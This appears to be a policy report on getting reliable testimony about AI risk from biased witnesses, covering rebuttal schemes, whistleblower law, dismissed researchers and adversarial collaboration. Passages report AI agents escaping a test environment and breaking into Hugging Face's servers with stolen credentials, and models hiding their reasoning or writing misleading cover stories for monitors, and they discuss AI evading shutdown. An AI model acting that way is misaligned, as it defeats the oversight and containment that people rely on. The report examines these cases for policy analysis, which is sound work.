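Even insiders with opposed interests can't bring out the whole truth if each speaks only once. Krishna and Morgan show that a right of rebuttal can fix this. In a simplified version, the developer names a number, and the critic may accept it or name a lower one. If the critic objects, the developer can concede or insist. If the developer concedes, the official uses the critic's number. If the developer insists, the official adds 0.2 to the developer's original number. Suppose the truth is 0.5, so the developer wants the official to use 0.6 and the critic wants 0.4.

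- If the developer inflates its number to 0.6, the critic answers 0.5. Insisting would lead to 0.8, which is 0.2 away from what the developer wants. Conceding leads to 0.5, which is only 0.1 away, so the developer concedes.
- If the developer honestly says 0.5 and the critic claims 0.4, conceding would put the developer 0.2 away from what it wants. Insisting leads to 0.7, which is 0.1 away, so the developer insists and the critic ends up much worse off than if it had kept quiet.

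The developer therefore gains nothing by inflating its number, and the critic loses by attacking an honest one. (The rule needs adjusting near the top of the scale, where there is no room to add 0.2.) A hearing in which each side simply replies to the other doesn't create these incentives, because the critic loses nothing by making a false objection.

Witnesses with the same bias can be more useful if the official questions them separately. Suppose two developers both know how safe a model is, and the official will act on the lower of their two safety ratings. If one is honest, the other can't gain by exaggerating. But the method fails if they coordinate, because both can exaggerate by the same amount and get the decision they want.

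### Where the assumptions fail

All these results assume that both witnesses know the facts. A rival developer may want the government to know about a flaw in OpenAI's unreleased model, but it has never seen the model. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a rare exception. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and entered Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI could examine what its agents had sent and Hugging Face could examine what had arrived, so an official with both sets of logs could check either company's account against the other's.

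An opponent who doesn't know the answers can still suggest questions. A competing developer, for example, knows which tests a careful company would run and what the logs should contain, so it can help a committee decide what to demand.

The official also has to know how biased each witness is. In the rebuttal scheme, suppose the developer's bias is really 0.2, so that it wants 0.7 when the truth is 0.5. It can now report 0.6 and insist if challenged, because 0.8 is closer to 0.7 than 0.5 is. The critic expects this and doesn't challenge the 0.6. Even if the official knows the biases, the witnesses may doubt that the official would carry out the threat to choose 0.7 when nobody believes that number.

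Having more experts available can be harmful when their biases are hidden. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models an official who consults experts one at a time, at a cost, without knowing which are biased. A biased expert has reason to imitate an unbiased one so that the official stops asking. This can make each expert's advice so much less informative that the official is worse off with more experts, more trustworthy experts or lower-cost consultations. The result depends on the official being unable to commit in advance to a number of consultations, so a committee can partly avoid the problem by publishing its witness list before the first hearing and keeping to it.

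Collusion is hard to rule out, since companies that oppose each other on one question often have common interests on others. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic over chip smuggling, but in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The investment gives each company something to lose if the other does badly, even if their quarrel is sincere. An official should ask about such ties before treating two witnesses as opponents.

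### Who opposes whom

The table shows who would gain from looser or stricter rules on four questions. Its entries are based on how each party earns money and may differ from the party's public positions. "Open weights" means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can run or modify the model. "Licensing" means requiring government permission to train or release a model.

| Question | Gain from looser rules | Gain from stricter rules | What they know first-hand |
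|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports to China | Chip designers and distributors; Chinese developers | American developers that compete with Chinese ones | Sellers know their orders; developers know what a given number of chips can train |
| Open weights | Companies that publish weights; firms that build on them; sellers of computing power to run them | Developers that sell access to closed models | Anyone can test published weights; only the developer has its earlier results |
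| Licensing | Small and new developers | Testing firms; perhaps large developers that can afford the paperwork | Developers know their own models; testing firms know those they have examined |
| Liability for harm | Developers | Injured people; businesses that use AI and want the developer to pay for its failures | Developers know about failures in testing; users know about failures at work |

Open weights come closest to what the theory requires. Once the weights are public, a competitor can run its own tests and publish the results, and the developer can reply. But nobody can recall weights that others have already copied, so the evidence comes too late for a decision about that model, though it can inform the next one.

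American AI developers and chip sellers have strongly opposed interests in chip exports, but they don't have equal knowledge of them. A developer can explain how much a Chinese competitor would gain from 50,000 more chips, but it is a much less reliable source on how many chips reach China, because it can't see the seller's order book. For that number, an official would do better to ask those who handle the chips, such as distributors, shippers and data centre operators, who may blame each other for any that go missing.

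In October 2026, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A committee considering such a bill could question both a company that built an AI system and a hospital that bought it. Both would want to avoid paying for a mistake, and each has records that bear on who was responsible.

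The industry is also divided on regulation more generally. According to the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after late changes, according to the analysis. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2026. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. A committee can use such splits by asking each company to respond in writing to the other's strongest claim.

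### Where the leading developers lean the same way

On other questions, the leading developers have much the same stake. All of them would generally prefer to keep their training data secret, to pay less when their models cause harm, and to follow one national set of rules rather than a different set in each state. Their agreement on these points is therefore weak evidence that they are right. If one developer has already said that liability would damage innovation, hearing it from two more adds little information.

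Federal pre-emption, under which a national law overrides state laws, is a current example. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Developers that sell across the country would save money by following a single law. If they all testify that state laws are unworkable, a legislator learns little about whether they are. The legislator would learn more if a developer defended a state law that costs it money, though even then the developer might expect the law to cost its competitors more.

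Officials learn even less from very general agreement. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), Representative Greg Landsman said, "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated." A company can sincerely want regulation and still oppose every rule that would change what it does. Legislators can ask each company to name a rule it supports that would have delayed one of its own past releases.

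Agreement that AI is dangerous is harder to interpret because people disagree about whether such warnings help or hurt the companies. For example, Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

### Employees as separate witnesses

Employees resemble the experts in Krishna and Morgan's model more than competitors do. They can see many of the same records as their employer, and some want the government to make a different decision, but companies have sometimes made it expensive for them to say so.

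In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protections. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter objecting that broad confidentiality terms kept them from raising their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

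Insiders can stay silent even when no contract requires it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of highly advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, people whose job was to influence officials also had a say in what research those officials could read.

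### What whistleblower law protects

SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers or using contracts to stop them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees, according to CalMatters. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) adds that the person who made a report must receive monthly updates, and that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. Those summaries could later make it harder for a board to claim it didn't know about a reported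 danger.

The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may fall outside it. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff, but only if they report a suspected violation of law. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The act also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who goes to a newspaper can't rely on it.

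Some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer, because that depends on how much computing power the company has used in training, and many companies don't publish the figure. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to be large enough for the stricter duties. An employee at another company might have had to look up a trade secret to find out whether the law would protect them if they reported a danger.

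The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, such as when authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The report must concern a suspected breach of EU law, but ignoring a serious risk can itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The directive is probably less useful to someone working in San Francisco.

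The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and private-sector protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even when nobody has broken a law. Unlike SB 53, it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Neither had become law by August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote.

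The lower threshold matters to policymakers mainly because it lets employees report earlier. An employee who has to point to a catastrophic risk will tend to wait for more evidence, and by then the government may have fewer options.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni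 had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. The public statements that Chan reports don't settle the matter, but documents might. A committee could ask OpenAI for the policies and the investigation's findings, and METR for the messages it received. METR has a stake too, because it depends on companies like OpenAI for access. But it has its own copy of much of the correspondence, which makes it harder for either side to misdescribe what Korbak wrote.

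SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected conversations with METR, because outside evaluators aren't among the recipients the law lists. Legislators who want evaluators to hear from staff could add evaluators to that list.

The dismissals may also affect what officials hear from others. The three researchers wrote that communications about their departure had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have an interest in that claim, but it could be true even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them. Colleagues who can't see the evidence may decide it is safer to keep quiet, so a sudden drop in complaints after a dismissal isn't evidence that conditions have improved.

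### Weighing what employees report

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Members of Congress reacted quickly, and LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the resignation was a large part of the motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill. But the top Democrat on one House committee told Solender "I think he's wrong" and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

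Coxon makes two claims. The first is about what his colleagues believe, which an employee is well placed to know, even after four months. Two current Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly said much the same. The second is that AI could kill everyone, and his time at Anthropic gives him less authority on that. A legislator who thinks Coxon is wrong about the danger can still accept that many people building the technology fear it.

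Giving up equity is evidence that Coxon meant what he said, because pretending would have cost him money. The strength of that evidence depends on what the shares were worth and what he expected to do next, and a committee could ask him about both. Employees who stay have a financial reason not to warn the public, because a warning could reduce the value of their shares. Other things being equal, a warning from them therefore deserves more weight than a reassurance. But some employees may worry more about losing the respect of colleagues who share their fears than about losing money.

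People with strong beliefs can be better at finding evidence but less open about what they find. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. A wider difference of opinion gives the adviser more reason to look for evidence that might persuade the decision maker, but it also leads the adviser to reveal less of that evidence. If that applies to AI companies, a researcher who joined out of fear of AI may have looked hardest for failures and be least inclined to mention the tests that went well, while an enthusiast on the product team would do the opposite. An official can ask each of them which result most weakened their own view.

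A dismissed employee with a grievance may exaggerate, and the company has reason to call any critic disgruntled. Policymakers can check both accounts against emails and test results from before the dispute, which neither side could have produced with the dispute in mind.

Officials could check several claims that Mills reports from people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Her sources said that the strongest internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A regulator with access could request the test logs and the models' written reasoning. The sources' fear that executives would put profits ahead of safety is harder to test, although a record of delayed or cancelled releases would help. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements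 could slow releases. Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. In the replies she reports, neither company denies the claims about the tests.

Officials can infer less than they might expect from the number of sources, which is more than two dozen. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% held these fears, a reporter could still find 100 people who did. The sources may also have learned of the same incident from the same internal discussion, in which case 24 accounts add little to one. Mills's sources don't all favour the same policy, since some thought the problems were fixable while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

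A government could find out how common these views are by drawing names at random from the staff list and interviewing those people in private. The interviewer should ask what each person saw directly, what they heard from colleagues and which records would show it. Employees chosen at random would also be less exposed than volunteers, because talking to the government wouldn't mark them as critics.

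## Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and write down, before seeing any results, what each result would mean for their views. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the method as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. When opponents testify before a committee instead, each chooses their own evidence, and the committee has to work out how much of it bears on their disagreement. Psychologists developed adversarial collaboration for disputes between academics, and it needs some changes before officials can use it on companies.

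Adversarial collaborators start with their dispute and look for evidence that neither side can easily explain away later. In an ordinary debate, each side can treat any new fact as support for its case, because neither had to commit itself beforehand. Peer reviewers usually see a study after the researchers have collected the data, when it is too late to fix a test that could only have come out one way. Expert panels mostly work from existing evidence towards a statement that every member can sign, which they can reach by leaving out whatever the members dispute.

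### How it works

The best-known early example is *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), by the psychologists Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman's earlier work had found that people often rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. For example, they think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description. He and Kahneman ran experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter.

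The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Each side states the other's view until the other accepts the statement. Sometimes this reveals that the two sides were using the same word for different things.
2. They find a question on which their views predict different answers.
3. They agree on a test and on a neutral arbiter, who settles arguments about the design and may also run the test or analyse the data.
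4. Each side records its predictions and says which results would count against its view.
5. They publish the results together, whoever they favour, and set out any disagreement that remains.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, although five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues know of no collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

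Most participants found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though some only under the right conditions. These figures probably make adversarial collaboration look better than it is, because everyone who replied came from a project that had finished or nearly finished.

Three of the 29 had been arbiters. One analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so as not to favour either side. Arbiters also paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side separately and chased people who missed deadlines. They could see what each team would have done alone, and reported that the teams would often have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results. When an official receives one study from a company and another from its critics, the studies may contradict each other for the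 same reason.

### A test of two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration compared two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. In global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and areas at the front of the brain play a central part. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a network affect one another, and the network that matters is mainly at the back of the brain.

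*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, 2025) describes tests run by Cogitate, a consortium with no commitment to either theory. It reports that the consortium and the theories' proponents agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and how to interpret possible outcomes. The researchers then showed images to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods.

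Each theory got some predictions right and some important ones wrong. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried less information about some features of the images than workspace theory implied.

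The field remained divided after the consortium announced its initial findings in 2023. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, which PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes as a low point. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts one clear concession, by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He admitted losing a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would by then have found the seat of consciousness in the brain.

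A legislator doesn't need either side to concede, though. Anyone can now look up what each theory's proponents predicted and where they were wrong, and a committee would gain a lot from a similar record for a company and its critics. The time required is a bigger obstacle. Cogitate says the project began at a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, and the paper appeared in April 2025. An AI developer would have replaced the disputed model several times in those seven years.

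### The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, applied the method to a question that no experiment can settle soon. It asked whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, neither camp had changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments for long enough.

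For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and two domain experts. All 11 had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved the experts in this group.

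The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. In a survey at the end, the two groups described each side's best arguments in much the same terms. For example, both gave as sceptical arguments that killing every human would be hard and that the case for catastrophe was mostly theoretical.

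They still disagreed almost as much as before. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that drop had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave policy responses to AI as the reason. The project coincided with a surge of public and political attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

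Hearing only "20% against 0.12%" could mislead a committee into thinking that the sceptics consider AI harmless. Several of them said that even a 1% risk would be high. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, at least on cognitive work, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population, the median risk estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

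Much of the dispute was about speed. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to keep changing slowly, while concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as unusual as advanced AI. Neither position is easy to test by 2030.

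### Finding and scoring cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would shift the views of one or both sides of a disagreement. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 candidates. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour. All but one would resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and what they would consider the risk of catastrophe to be if the answer was yes.

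Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's *value of information*, which measures how much a person could expect to learn from the answer. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her possible future estimates have to average out to her present one, so her estimate after a "no" must be

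(20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% ≈ 15.7%

The score compares her uncertainty before and after she learns the answer. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty starts at 0.2173. A "yes" would raise it to 0.2575, because her new probability of 28% would be closer to 50%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.1887. She gives "yes" a 35% chance and "no" a 65% chance, so her expected uncertainty after the answer is about 0.2128. She can therefore expect the answer to reduce her uncertainty by about 0.0045, which is 2% of what an infallible oracle would remove by telling her whether the catastrophe will happen.

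That number is small but similar to the scores of the best questions for the concerned group. An alarming event can score even lower if nobody expects it. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but gave this only a 0.25% chance.

The table gives each group's median answers for five of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row don't have to be consistent with each other the way Alice's are.

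| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance of "yes" (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate after "yes" / "no" | Sceptics' risk estimate after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
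| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence rather than just copy their peers. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if the safety researchers changed their minds. A committee hoping to persuade doubtful colleagues should therefore find out whom those colleagues would believe before it chooses its witnesses.

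The last row matters to legislators for a different reason, because it shows that people can argue at length about something that has no bearing on their main disagreement. The two groups disagreed sharply about whether the government would require testing, but the median participant's estimate did not depend on the answer in either group.

The first question in the table was the best for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

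- If the evaluator finds the dangerous abilities, Blake would go to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap would *widen* to about 30 points.
- If it doesn't, Blake would stay near 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, which leaves a gap of about 19 points.

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, and the researchers combined these into 22%. If the two outcomes are weighted by that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before (Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points). So the best crux that 22 people found in two months would narrow the gap by about a twentieth, mostly because Yael would become less worried if nothing bad were found.

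Better questions may exist. Rosenberg and colleagues think it likely that no single question would greatly reduce so large a disagreement, but one could if the two sides differed mainly over whether some event will happen. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, and both think catastrophe is very likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Once they knew whether it had, their estimates would be close. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already contributes the full 0.1%.

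Opponents also need to agree in advance on what the wording of a crux means, or they will argue about it afterwards. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, doesn't by itself settle the question about replication, resources and shutdown. "Evading shutdown" might mean opening accounts with several cloud providers, so that copies survive when one provider shuts its copies down, or it might mean breaking into secured data centres, which is much harder.

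People are also poor judges of what would change their minds. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that the two deadly events would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. After an hour on a version of the same question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some later lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention. It is worth recording what people say would change their minds, but a committee shouldn't count on them to follow through.

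### What "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" have in common

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop that included people who wrote two widely read and very different forecasts. "AI 2027" describes AI that automates its own research and rapidly becomes superhuman. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. Participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

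Five authors of the two works then joined the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini to write Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had risked his OpenAI equity, with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen on one side, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the other. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Their shared predictions include these:

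- By 2027 or 2028, AI could outscore the best humans on all the capability benchmarks cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably.
- "Strong AGI", which can do virtually everything humans can at least as well as the best of them, will probably not arrive before 2029.
- In early 2029 people will still do most jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently.
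- On the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect.

The prediction about science has already proved wrong, at least in theoretical computer science. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which solves a central problem in logic faster than most researchers had thought possible. One of the company's internal models found the core algorithm with no human input.

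AI has largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the first prediction is on course. But the authors called it only "possible", and said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight. Almost no outcome could prove either statement wrong. The best available evidence on reliability is mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional 41.3% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, but three years remain before the deadline.

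In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by AI agents that are consistent with the prediction about misalignment. Whether each one qualifies is debatable, because the essay includes no test for it.

The two sides may no longer share the prediction about strong AGI. At the time of the essay, the three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose authors all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An official who relied on the 2025 agreement would have been out of date within about a year, so such joint statements should include a revision date.

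The policy agreements may last longer. All six authors wanted regular independent audits of the most advanced systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that secret, rapid gains in AI capabilities would be dangerous. A legislator can act on these points without deciding whose forecast for the 2030s is right.

### When one side has money at stake

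Participants in these projects had opinions and reputations to defend, but most wouldn't have lost a fortune if their opponents had been right. A company with a model ready for release might lose one. It can refuse to take part, or agree and then spend months negotiating the design while it sells the product. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theories are especially likely to stay away, and they suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory if its main proponents decline. A company has more reason than a professor to decline. If it does, a committee could ask a former employee or a large customer to argue its case, although neither can supply the company's records.

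A company can deliberately agree to a test that poses little threat to its claims, which is harder to spot than a refusal to be tested. Even sincere researchers can end up with such a test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a different collaboration on consciousness, notes that looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises. The test may then concern something peripheral to the theories, so their supporters can dismiss a bad result.

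Calculating the value of information can expose the trick before anyone runs the test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack unaided. The company proposes a test that would catch only 10% of models with that ability but would never give a false alarm. A critic's test would catch 80% of them but would also wrongly flag 10% of models without the ability. A pass would lower the official's estimate to 18% on the company's test and to 5% on the critic's. By the measure used for Alice, the company's test would remove about 7% of the official's uncertainty and the critic's about 38%.

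The arbiter can estimate such detection rates by trying both tests on older models whose abilities are already known. The official should supply the starting probability, because an interested party can make a good test look worthless by claiming that no result would change its mind, and nobody can check that claim. It is more useful to ask the company what it will do after each result, such as delaying the release by 90 days, because outsiders can see whether it does so.

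### A version for a legislature

A committee should start with one factual claim that matters to a pending decision and that somebody could test within weeks. "Our safeguards prevent this model from helping a novice break into a hospital network" would do, once both sides have agreed what counts as a novice and as help. "Regulation will destroy our lead over China" would not. The whole process could take about 90 days:

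1. **Day 1.** The committee publishes the claim, names the company and a critic, and lists five possible arbiters with no financial ties to either. Each side strikes out two names.
2. **Day 15.** Each side submits a statement of the other's view, which the other signs or corrects.
3. **Day 30.** The sides agree on a test. If they can't, each proposes one and the arbiter runs both, so a company can't replace a demanding test with an easy one.
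4. **Day 40.** Both sides publish their predictions as probabilities and say what they will do after each result.
5. **Day 75.** The arbiter's staff finish testing a fixed version of the model, and someone who doesn't know which results favour which side analyses the data.
6. **Day 90.** The arbiter publishes the results, with a short statement from each side. Neither side can block publication.

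Stating predictions as numbers would by itself improve most hearings. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people in policy debates, including congressional hearings on AI, tend to assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely state the probability they start from.

The arbiter would need the model, its safeguards, the relevant test logs and enough computing power to run the experiments. The critic wouldn't need the model's weights, because the arbiter could run the critic's test on the company's premises. The arbiter could then remove dangerous details from the report. The company should certify in writing that the tested version is the one it sells or uses internally, so that a false-statement law would apply if it had substituted a safer one.

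A committee can subpoena existing documents, but making a company take part in a new experiment would probably require a statute or a condition in a government contract. Without either of these, the committee can publish a register of refusals. Each entry should record what the committee asked for, the deadline, the company's reason and any alternative the arbiter offered. For example, if a company objects that outside access would endanger its security, the arbiter can offer to work on the company's machines. A refusal after that offer is more informative than the first one. Missing a deadline without the arbiter's permission should count as a refusal, or companies will stall instead.

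The register should also cover critics. An advocacy group that rejects every feasible test of its claims is also withholding evidence from the committee, and it may have donors who prefer the alarming answer.

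## Comparing what companies say with what they do

If a company refuses to take part in an adversarial collaboration, a committee can still look at what the company has already done. Companies buy chips, hire people, sign leases and delay products, and these choices sometimes show what they believe better than their testimony does. The choices are easy to overinterpret, though, because companies with quite different beliefs can make the same ones.

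### How an act can be evidence of a belief

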